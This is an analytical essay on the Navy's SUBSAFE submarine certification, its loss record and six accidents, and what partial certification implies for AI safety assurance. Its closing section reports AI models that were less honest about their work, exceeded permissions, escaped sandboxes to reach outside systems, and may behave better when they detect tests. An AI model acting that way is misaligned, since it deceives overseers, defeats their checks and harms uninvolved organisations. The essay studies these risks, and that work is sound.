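The Navy's loss record seems to be better evidence than two accidents. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, an average of one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years since SUBSAFE began. It has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified.

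If submarine losses had continued independently at the pre-SUBSAFE rate, the chance of one loss or none in 63 years would be about one in 60 million. Submarines clearly became safer, but this figure does not measure how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE.

The figure of 16 depends on what counts as a loss. Some submarines sank after leaving service, some sank and returned to duty, and others stayed afloat but were beyond repair. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 075* counts at least 23 submarines lost to accidents in the Navy's whole history. Cox's list includes 18 in commission that sank or ran aground for good from 1915 up to and including Thresher, leaving out combat losses, those that friendly forces sank or may have sunk, and USS Lancefish, which flooded at its pier in 1945. They divide by cause as follows:

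| Cause | Submarines lost |
|---|---|
| Collision | 5 |
| Running aground | 5 |
| Flooding or hull failure | 5 |
| Fire and battery explosion | 1 |
| Unknown | 2 |

More than half of these losses began with a collision or grounding, which SUBSAFE does not try to prevent. A fairer test would use only the five cases of flooding or hull failure. At that rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines to these causes since 1963. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. From 1946 to June 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines from all causes, a rate that would imply about 11 losses since then instead of 21. Only one of those three losses, Thresher's, began with flooding, and one accident is too few to give a reliable rate.

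Ending the earlier period in 1963 also exaggerates its danger. The Navy created SUBSAFE because it had just lost Thresher, so the period before the programme necessarily ends with a disaster. Even if nothing had changed, the following years would probably have looked somewhat safer.

Nuclear propulsion removed some of the old dangers. USS S-5 in 1920 and USS Squalus in 1939 flooded through the main air induction, the opening that supplied air to the engines on the surface. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine does not depend on closing such an opening every time it dives. Older submarines also spent much more time on the surface, where they could collide with other ships, and relied heavily on batteries that sometimes exploded. Four of the five groundings happened during the Second World War, when crews operated in dangerous and often poorly charted waters.

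A smaller fleet has fewer chances to lose a submarine. NASA recorded that production fell in the 1990s from five submarines a year to one every two years. The comparison should divide losses by submarines' time at sea. If that time had averaged half its earlier level, the expected 21 losses would fall to about 10. Fleet size alone is unlikely to explain the change, but it could explain a good part of it.

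Training and newer designs probably helped as well. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes the whole Navy's record since about 1990 as "extraordinarily good" by historic standards, and surface ships improved without SUBSAFE. However, the submarine force stopped losing vessels at sea after 1968, about 20 years before that wider improvement. Something specific to submarines made a difference, and SUBSAFE was plausibly part of it, along with nuclear propulsion and the training that came with it.

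Scorpion adds little to the case for certification. Sullivan said the evidence indicated a cause that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, but NAVSEA wrote in 2023 that the submarine sank "for unknown reasons". Cox reports that neither the court of inquiry nor a later technical group reached a firm conclusion, although the court listed a torpedo accident first. Sullivan was therefore too confident. If he was right, Scorpion's loss does not show what happens to a submarine without SUBSAFE.

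Counting losses is also a slow way to detect trouble. Sullivan described a 1980s review that found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" in SUBSAFE work. People had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements. No submarine sank as a result. Strong designs or luck may have prevented a loss until the Navy corrected the poorer work.

### Trust in the hull and risk-taking

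People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, an effect that researchers call risk compensation. If SUBSAFE certification had this effect on crews, it could have contributed to the accidents that the certified hulls helped them survive.

San Francisco's navigator sped up to get ahead of schedule, and Connecticut's captain wanted to send requests for spare parts in time. Neither of these known motives involves the strength of the hull. This is only weak evidence against risk compensation, because an officer may not notice that confidence in his submarine is affecting his decisions, and an investigator may not ask about it.

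Sullivan wanted sailors to have "full confidence in the safety of their submarine" so that they could concentrate on operating it. A crew that does not worry about its pipes may have more attention for navigation, but it may also become less alert to danger in general.

The complacency of the 1980s is the nearest documented example of how a reliable system can lead to more risk. It affected the people who designed, built and maintained submarines, and Sullivan did not say that captains became more reckless. Greeneville's demonstration shows another way this can happen. Nobody would have performed an emergency blow for visitors if they had expected the valves to fail, and the people in danger were aboard another ship.

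Trust in certification changed submarine operations most directly by allowing deeper dives. After Thresher sank, the Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could go. SUBSAFE certification now leads to permission for unrestricted operations, including dives to test depth. The Navy thus used some of the added safety to go deeper, which is reasonable when the certificate covers the danger involved. Certification would be a poor reason to go faster over an unsurveyed seabed, because it does not cover the risk of hitting the bottom.

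## What the cases share, and why crews are not certified as hulls are

None of the six accidents began with a failure of anything that SUBSAFE certifies.

| Submarine | What failed | Was a warning available aboard? | Who was harmed | Part played by certified systems | What the Navy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeneville, 2001 | Tracking of a nearby ship and a rushed periscope search | Yes, in the sonar data and finally on the computer | Nine dead and ten injured, all on the Ehime Maru | The emergency blow worked and drove the submarine into the ship | Regular tactical examinations for every crew, stricter rules on visitors |
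| San Francisco, 2005 | Voyage planning | Yes, on a chart in a drawer and in an earlier sounding | One sailor dead, 97 injured | The hull held and the blow slowly raised the submarine | New operations manual, safe operating envelope |
| Hartford, 2009 | Tracking of a nearby ship and general watchkeeping | Yes, in 50 minutes of sonar contact | 15 sailors with minor injuries | No reported failure, though the hull needed a patch | Review of collisions since 2001 |
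| Montpelier, 2012 | Periscope-depth procedures and exercise planning | Unclear | Nobody | No reported failure | Removed the captain, published little about other changes |
| Miami, 2012 | Protection against arson, then firefighting | Alarms sounded within minutes of the fire starting | At least seven people, mostly firefighters | The certificate no longer matched the opened-up submarine | Fire safety manual for ships under repair |
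| Connecticut, 2021 | Voyage planning and the response to odd soundings | Partly, in the soundings and survey data, but the seamount was uncharted | 11 sailors injured | The blow worked, but the hull's condition is not public | Navigation training for all crews, review of crew certification |

In each of the five accidents at sea, the crew did not know that something solid was close to the submarine, though at least four of the crews had evidence on board that could have alerted them. They also had suitable rules for most of what they got wrong. Breaking Defense reported that after Connecticut's grounding, Vice Admiral Bill Houston, the commander of the submarine force, said the Navy had "very rigorous navigation safety procedures" and that the submarine's leaders had fallen short of them. If he is right, more procedures will do little good unless someone can tell whether crews follow them.

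The choice of cases explains part of this pattern. A list of accidents outside SUBSAFE's scope excludes any that began with a burst pipe, so it cannot show how safe the pipes are. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, which is better evidence of their safety.

Miami does not fit the pattern, because better navigation would not have affected a fire in dry dock. Neither its SUBSAFE certificate nor its crew's training for sea had covered the condition it was in, and stricter certification of navigation would not change that.

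### Crews do have certificates

The Navy certifies hulls, and it also assesses the crews who navigate them. Cavanaugh listed a series of checks on Connecticut's crew. The squadron ran a combat readiness evaluation in October 2019. A training centre in San Diego assessed the crew in July 2020 and gave it advanced training in April 2021. The crew was evaluated and certified for deployment in May and had its mid-deployment check in August.

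About four months before the submarine hit a seamount, the Navy had certified its crew's ability to navigate. But the Navy had much weaker evidence about the crew than it requires about a hull.

### How the evidence differs

A crew that knows an inspection is coming can prepare for it, as Connecticut's did, whereas a weld is equally strong whether or not an auditor is present. Inspectors also see only the people who are there at the time. The May evaluation missed a newly arrived navigation supervisor and the quartermaster, and according to Cavanaugh, the squadron did not test either man in that job until August.

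Even a crew that behaves normally during an inspection gives inspectors only a small sample of its work. Suppose a watch team mishandles one lost sounding in ten. It has a 90 percent chance of passing a single drill and a 59 percent chance of passing five in a row. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, inspectors would need to run 29 drills:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the drills are independent of each other. A shipyard avoids the problem with critical pipe joints by testing each one and keeping a record of the result.

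Those results support what retired vice admiral Paul E. Sullivan called a "pyramid of signatures" in Electric Boat's *Podcast on Ship Certification with Admiral (ret.) Paul Sullivan* (2021). The officials who sign for the whole submarine rely on signatures from the level below, and so on down to the engineers and tradespeople who did the work. All of them have to know what they are signing for. Sullivan said that on Thresher people had signed for incomplete work. He worried that everyone now gets into the habit of signing without reading, for example by accepting an app's terms and conditions.

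Navigation also requires signatures, but people can give them with little evidence that the work is correct. Five people had to review and sign San Francisco's charts. Connecticut's captain, Commander Aljilani, signed the navigation plan on 30 September 2021 and approved it in the electronic chart system the next day, yet the crew had left at least ten charted hazards improperly marked. A weld inspector has to produce a reading for each joint, but nobody had to produce a record showing that each hazard was on the plan.

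Judgements about people are even harder to check. The Navy removed Aljilani and two other leaders "due to loss of confidence", according to U.S. 7th Fleet's *USS Connecticut (SSN 22) Command Leadership Relief* (2021). An admiral can have good reasons for losing confidence in a captain, but a second inspector cannot measure that confidence against a specification, so the Navy has no clear point at which it must act.

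### How long an approval lasts

A certified pipe joint keeps its approval until someone disturbs it or an inspection falls due, but a crew changes all the time. Of the nine people whose arrival dates Cavanaugh gave, including Aljilani, five had joined after the combat readiness evaluation of October 2019. One of the five, the quartermaster, had stood the same watch aboard in March 2020. Those who stay can become better or worse at their jobs.

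The Navy repeats its checks on crews. It usually checks a submarine's crew between the second and fourth months of a six-month deployment, but does not require a check on deployments of less than three months.

The Navy let surface ships keep sailing after their crews' certifications expired, whereas a submarine that misses a SUBSAFE inspection can lose permission to submerge. In September 2017 the GAO told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. That summer two destroyers based there, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. An expired certification does not prove that a crew is incompetent, and Connecticut's crew held a current one at the time of its accident.

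### Who can say no

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, devoted a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to SUBSAFE. She called the division between programme managers, the technical authority and the compliance office a separation of powers, or less formally a three-legged stool.

The separation that NASA found in 2002 was incomplete. Rear Admiral Phil Davis headed both the organisation that bought new submarines and the directorate to which the compliance office reported. But the technical authority was under a different admiral, so a manager in a hurry still needed consent from someone outside his organisation.

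Connecticut's squadron had several of these roles at once. It prepared the crew for deployment, investigated the collision with the pier and evaluated the crew's navigation. If its commander had failed the crew on that evaluation, he would also have been reporting that his squadron's efforts had not worked.

The squadron had an advantage over an outsider because it knew the crew well and had already warned Aljilani twice in writing. Higher commands could have refused to approve the deployment, but they relied partly on the squadron for information. Although officers from Task Force 74 joined the August check, the task force's commander did not recall hearing about the pier collision.

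### The pressure to deploy

NASA summed up the Navy's position on hulls as "no certification, no submarine", and judged the programme relatively immune to budget pressure. But the people who certify hulls still face deadlines, and in 2021 Electric Boat expected to be certifying at least three submarines at once. Sullivan thought the biggest challenge would be physical stamina, because a good safety culture helps little if people are too tired to act on it.

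When the fleet badly needs a submarine, it is easier to accept a promise that the crew will improve than to overlook a missing weld record. On 21 May 2021, six days before Connecticut left, Submarine Forces Pacific recommended it for deployment although the crew had not finished an upgrade in what the Navy called "Operational Fundamentals". The command said that the crew was on course to finish before sailing and that a check during the deployment would monitor its progress.

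Sullivan said that senior officials who have signed off on a new submarine, including the shipbuilder's president and the Navy's programme manager, go along on its first dive. He thought they would not otherwise take enough care before signing. Commanders who approve a crew for a deployment of several months usually cannot share the risk in this way.

### Should navigation have its own SUBSAFE?

The Navy could create a similar programme for navigation and command. It would need fixed requirements, recorded evidence and an outside office with the power to keep a submarine in port.

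The argument for certifying crews is that collisions and groundings are now the main danger. They have killed ten people since 2001 and put submarines out of service for years, while no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk. One objection is that flooding is rare partly because of the Navy's efforts to prevent it, so moving inspectors from piping to navigation could make it more common again. This is a good reason to fund a crew programme separately, but it doesn't show that the Navy should do without one.

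The programme would also need requirements that someone could check, and much of what matters in navigation leaves no material record. A log may show that an officer received an unusual depth sounding, but not how seriously he took it. But many of the mistakes in these accidents were failures to carry out specific tasks. An inspector could establish whether Connecticut's crew had marked every charted hazard, followed the procedure for lost soundings and reviewed the temporary route. Greeneville's recorder showed how long the submarine had stayed on each course. A programme could cover duties like these and let the captain make decisions such as when to slow down.

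For this to work, the Navy would have to make more of its rules compulsory. Its operations manual often says only what a navigator "should" do. It also lets the captain decide whether the operational safety officer makes an independent check, whereas a programme manager cannot cancel a SUBSAFE audit.

Crew turnover is a different problem, because it would soon make an approval out of date. The Navy could adapt re-entry control, the procedure for work that disturbs certified equipment, such as opening a pipe joint, and apply it when a navigator is replaced. The nine people on Cavanaugh's list had arrived at an average rate of about one every three months. A full evaluation each time would be impractical for a crew already away from home two days out of three. A short test of the new person with the rest of the watch would be more practical and might catch many of the important problems. It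 would not catch habits that decline while the same people stay aboard, or a team that is weak even though each member is qualified.

An outside office might also weaken the captain's sense of responsibility. Officers who expect an outsider to find their mistakes may check less carefully, as some of San Francisco's officers did when they trusted headquarters' route. The office could reduce this danger, though probably not remove it, by judging only whether a crew was fit to sail and taking no part in approving routes.

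The objection most rooted in SUBSAFE's history is that a wider programme would lose its rigour. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the narrow scope was deliberate. This is a strong argument against adding navigation to SUBSAFE itself, but the Navy already runs separate programmes, such as Deep Submergence and Naval Reactors, that cover human conduct as well as equipment. NASA's chart shows Naval Reactors as both technical authority and compliance checker, so strict standards for crews may not require separating those roles as SUBSAFE does for hulls.

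These points support a separate programme for the parts of navigation that leave records, but not a certificate for good judgement. A commander who trusted such a certificate might ignore later signs of trouble, much as Connecticut's squadron treated the pier collision as an anomaly. The navigation programme would have had a good chance of catching the planning errors on San Francisco and Connecticut, and a smaller chance of preventing Hartford's collision.

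### Options short of a new programme

Independent investigators would make it easier to find fault with commanders ashore. Cavanaugh came from the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, but at least four of his 13 team members came from submarine commands. Two were from Submarine Forces Pacific, one of the organisations that the fleet commander, Admiral Paparo, later said had missed opportunities to correct Connecticut's problems. An investigation needs some submariners because they know what to look for, but it would be more credible if they came from commands that had no part in approving the crew.

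Investigators also need people to speak freely. Cavanaugh's team advised nine people of their legal rights before interviewing them, because the investigation might lead to punishment. A separate safety board, which did not share privileged witness statements with Cavanaugh, may have heard franker accounts. The public learns less from a safety board's inquiry, so the Navy has reason to keep both kinds of investigation.

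An accident investigation comes too late for the people the accident harmed. In the Electric Boat podcast, Sullivan advised treating a near miss as if the casualty had happened. On Connecticut, Aljilani periodically found errors in navigation plans but did not formally review how they had occurred. Outside investigators could examine such errors if crews reported them.

Unannounced observation would address the problem of crews preparing for inspections. It is harder to arrange on a submarine than in a shipyard, since nobody can board one at sea without the crew noticing. The squadron now proposes the scope of the mid-deployment check, and two higher commands have to agree to it. The Navy could instead send observers from another squadron at short notice and have them stay for a week or more. Most crews would struggle to keep up an unusually high standard for that long. The observers would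 still be unlikely to see a rare emergency, and they would take up bunks the submarine may need.

Regular review of recorded voyage data looks more promising because it could show how a crew behaves when nobody is watching. Cavanaugh's team reconstructed the hours before Connecticut's grounding from its electronic chart system, gyroscope data, engine orders and fathometer logs. Reviewers ashore could examine the same kinds of records after an ordinary voyage. A submarine that attempts a sounding every 15 minutes makes 96 attempts a day, so a reviewer could learn much more about how a crew handles lost soundings from a month of records than from a few drills.

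The assistant navigator already had to review the navigation logs at least once a day. On Connecticut he was responsible for some of the worst errors, so the reviewer should come from outside the submarine. Records also have gaps. For example, Connecticut's deck log did not show that the executive officer had taken over as command duty officer, the captain's stand-in. If the Navy used the reviews mainly to punish people, crews might learn to keep tidy logs without navigating any better. Secrecy and the time the reviews take would also limit them, though software could pick out simple problems such as an unmarked hazard.

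The Navy could also automate some of the crew's duties, as Cavanaugh proposed with chart warnings. Engineers can test whether a warning appears under stated conditions, which is firmer evidence than a sailor's promise to check the chart. The Navy could then require the equipment to work before a submarine sailed. Greeneville went to sea with a broken sonar repeater because the rules allowed it. A stricter rule would have kept the submarine in port until the repeater was fixed.

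Giving software part of the watch depends on the equipment being right. Connecticut's digital depth display stayed steady while the seabed rose, so a crew that trusted it could have felt safe. Such software needs its own careful testing, including with missing and misleading signals.

Of these options, the review of voyage data should come first, because it uses records that submarines already make and covers ordinary work, which inspections of Connecticut had failed to examine.

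### Reforms since the Connecticut grounding

On 17 November 2021, Houston and Rear Admiral Jeffrey Jablon, commander of Submarine Forces Pacific, ordered a "navigation stand-down". Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that crews had to review navigation safety but could keep operating, unlike aviation crews under a similar order.

The submarine force also began a "Wholeness Review" of its training and certification system. In April 2022 the U.S. Pacific Fleet said the review had to produce clear guidance on balancing missions with safety. The force was to report its findings to the Navy's two main fleet commanders within 30 days of finishing the review.

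Paparo's guidance was "if there is a doubt, there is no doubt: operating safely comes first." He also wrote that the Navy could not become a "risk averse or zero defect organization". Both statements are reasonable, but a squadron commander following them must still decide how much doubt is enough to hold a submarine back, whereas for a pipe joint, the specification largely settles in advance how much doubt is acceptable.

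The submarine force was also adding a leadership assessment to how it qualifies officers for command, and had completed two pilot studies during courses for future captains. Three weeks before the grounding, Submarine Forces Pacific had told Connecticut's squadron to stop holding pre-deployment training for Seawolf-class submarines away from their home port, because it was concerned about the crews' time away and their morale. Cavanaugh found that the heavy schedule had not contributed to the accident.

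The U.S. Navy said in its public summary that it was "urgently implementing" improvements to deployment training and certification. The Wholeness Review was still under way in April 2022, and the Navy does not appear to have published its conclusions since. It is therefore unclear whether squadrons still evaluate the crews they have prepared for deployment.

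## What certifying only some properties means for AI systems

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), like navies, examine some properties of what they build more strictly than others. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared SUBSAFE with safety practices in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and finance, and asked what AI developers could borrow from them.

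The comparison of five industries focuses mainly on the kind of evidence SUBSAFE requires. A probabilistic analysis estimates how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do. A deterministic analysis picks severe accidents in advance and requires proof that the system can survive them, however unlikely they are. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. All five industries mix the two approaches. SUBSAFE is strongly deterministic, because nobody can verify an estimated probability the way they can verify a pressure test.

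Touzet and colleagues want deterministic proof against the worst dangers of AI, and argue that the probability of some harms must be zero. This is a stricter standard than the "maximum reasonable assurance" the Navy seeks through SUBSAFE, since a pipe that has passed its pressure test can still fail under a load that nobody tested.

The paper is also imprecise about what SUBSAFE covers. It gives onboard fires as an example of the hazards that submarine engineers must prove a vessel can withstand, but SUBSAFE does not cover fire. The error matters little to the paper's argument about evidence, but it shows how easily people can assume that a strict programme protects against more than it does. Touzet and colleagues do not discuss accidents outside SUBSAFE's scope, so any lesson for AI from Greeneville or Connecticut is an inference beyond what the paper says.

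AI developers can't yet supply deterministic proof of safety. Engineers specify a submarine's parts before anyone builds them, whereas an AI model gets its behaviour from training, which automatically adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit data. Nobody can list every accident that a general-purpose model might cause. A model may also satisfy the wording of a safety rule while defeating its purpose, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test.

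### A guarantee about small changes to a picture

One kind of AI certificate resembles a pressure test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, describes it for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

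Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and has the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. The whole procedure is called a smoothed classifier. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the result, because the noisy copies would still look much the same. The answer cannot change within a radius R:

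R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes about 2.33 and 0.01 becomes about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

To measure a change against R, one squares the change in each colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A sticker that covered just 10 by 10 pixels and changed each colour value there by half would measure about 8.7, so the certificate does not cover it.

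It also does not guarantee that the label is right. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign in 99 percent of the noisy copies gets the same radius as one that identifies it correctly in 99 percent. The certificate covers only the stability of one label under small changes, not what happens next, such as whether a car brakes. Even this guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the user estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies.

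On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and his colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in 2022. These advances do not extend easily to a chatbot, for which stability is not always desirable. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is a tiny change that ought to reverse the response. At the end of 2025, Touzet and colleagues judged that nobody could verify the safety of advanced AI with the certainty expected of traditional engineering.

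### Proof and the world it describes

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much broader guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or at least establish a limit on the probability that it does not.

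Such a proof holds only as far as the world model is accurate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that for the most serious threats, nobody will soon have an accurate enough model or precise enough measurements of the starting conditions. Proving that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require predicting its effects throughout the human body. Submariners face a simpler version of this problem, since an officer can calculate a safe operating envelope correctly and still hit a seamount that is missing from the chart.

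Later in 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wrote that it was "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". It still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In 2025, by contrast, Touzet and colleagues saw the difficulty of verifying current models as a reason to invest urgently in new designs that people could verify.

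These positions overlap, since Dalrymple's scheme also allows for limits on probability. They differ mainly on how accurate a world model can be, which depends on the task. Dickson's objection is strong for biology but much weaker for a program that must stay within its own part of a computer's memory, because people designed the computer and know its rules. Proofs therefore look more promising for the software that confines a model than for everything the model might do.

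### What current assessments cover

Developers mostly assess their strongest models through tests and monitoring. Some now want to combine the results into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The paper finds significant limitations in the safety cases developed so far by researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting a system to behave as people intend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already acknowledged that nobody knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

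A safety case also has to define the system it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, began with the question "What is the system?" The system could be the model alone, or the model with its tools, permissions and human supervisors. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) favours assessing the whole system in its setting. The submarine accidents support this approach, because submarines with sound hulls still had accidents when they were navigated poorly.

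OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wants developers to document their safety measures before continuing any such run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

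The guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to later use by employees or the public. A training run could meet every guideline and still produce a model that is unsafe to release.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in more detail. Someone has to write a dissent report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument.

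These vetoes resemble the power of SUBSAFE's technical authority, but the people using them have less evidence to rely on. A Navy engineer can compare an ultrasound reading with a specification, while OpenAI's leaders have to judge an argument about a system that nobody fully understands. They also work for the company that wants to train the system.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but thought that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusted listing risks and dealing with each in turn. SUBSAFE's boundary is also a list, but his objection is stronger for AI than for submarines because the Navy understands the physics of flooding and has revised its list for decades.

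OpenAI's broader policies have limits too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on "severe harm", which its April 2025 version defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The sinking of the Ehime Maru would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

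OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from tests of narrower properties. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, and a new version would need its own tests.

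Outside assessors are also starting work at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
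- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims could be true of a model that openly helps a criminal. The third is also about the past, so it gives limited assurance about a later model. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, along with the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

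| Assessment | Property examined | Conditions | Who it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Behaviour, containment and monitoring | Reinforcement learning | People whose systems a model might reach |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Catastrophic and systemic risks | Released models and some internal use | The public |
| Preparedness Framework | Safeguards against severe harm | Highly capable models | Large numbers of people |
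| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and staying within authorised limits | Internal tests of one version | Users and owners of outside systems |
| Apollo's assessment | Covert subversion and whether monitors would detect it | Selected models over four months | Anyone whom a loss of control would harm |

### How long an assessment lasts

An assessment of an AI model, like one of a submarine's crew, can soon be out of date, because training keeps changing the model and people use it in new settings. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

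During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. A successful sandbox test is therefore little help in judging whether the same model is safe on an employee's computer.

The September guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a software vulnerability, undermines the safety case. This resembles the Navy's re-entry control for disturbed pipe joints, but it is harder to apply to AI because people may not realise that anything relevant has changed.

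Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the first proof would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

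OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new review. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which should reduce this problem.

Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a certificate of alignment would not be enough to show that people could stay in control.

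### Harm to people outside

In 2026 OpenAI and other developers disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of real organisations (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Like the people on the Ehime Maru, those organisations had no part in the activity that affected them. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish the findings of an investigation.

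But the causes were different. Greeneville's emergency blow worked as designed and killed people whom SUBSAFE was never meant to protect. A sandbox is supposed to protect outsiders, so when a model escapes, the sandbox has failed at its own purpose, which is more like a leak in a certified hull. Better sandboxes could therefore prevent some of these AI incidents, whereas better valves would not have saved the Ehime Maru. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and looks for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to break out.

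People also disagree about how much risk outsiders should bear. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quoted, said that developers should run reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of doing so is their problem. Thezvi thought some interference could be acceptable if the damage was limited and the company paid for it. Heelan's standard may be impossible to meet in full, since no sandbox is perfect. Compensation is reasonable for a disrupted server but would be a poor remedy if people died.

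### A working function in the wrong setting

Greeneville's crew killed people by using a life-saving system in the wrong place. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had trained to keep working on long, difficult tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Employees who used the model encountered failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before allowing limited use again. It concluded that tests are most useful when they match the kinds and lengths of tasks people actually give a model.

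A short test may be accurate and still give a poor idea of how a model will perform on long tasks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independently of earlier steps. A test of 20 steps has about a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, but the unwanted action has about an 86 percent chance of occurring at least once in a task of 2,000 steps.

The emergency blow is a poor comparison because it does one thing and the crew can identify the main danger to others before starting it, whereas nobody can list every setting in which people might use a general-purpose model. Commander Waddle also chose to demonstrate the blow, while GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions without anyone telling it to. Rules for AI users like those the Navy adopted for its visitor cruises would address only part of the problem, because the model can take actions that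 users did not request.

### Better behaviour during tests

Connecticut's crew performed better for inspectors than in ordinary work. An AI model could do the same if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

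Frontier models have improved greatly since then, so these results may understate what current models can do. OpenAI's September guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. But recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour.

If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, inspectors need many more tests to find a problem. For a crew that mishandles one lost sounding in ten, 29 drills give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Now suppose a model fails at one task in ten but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will fail only one test in a hundred, so inspectors need 299 tests for the same chance:

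1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

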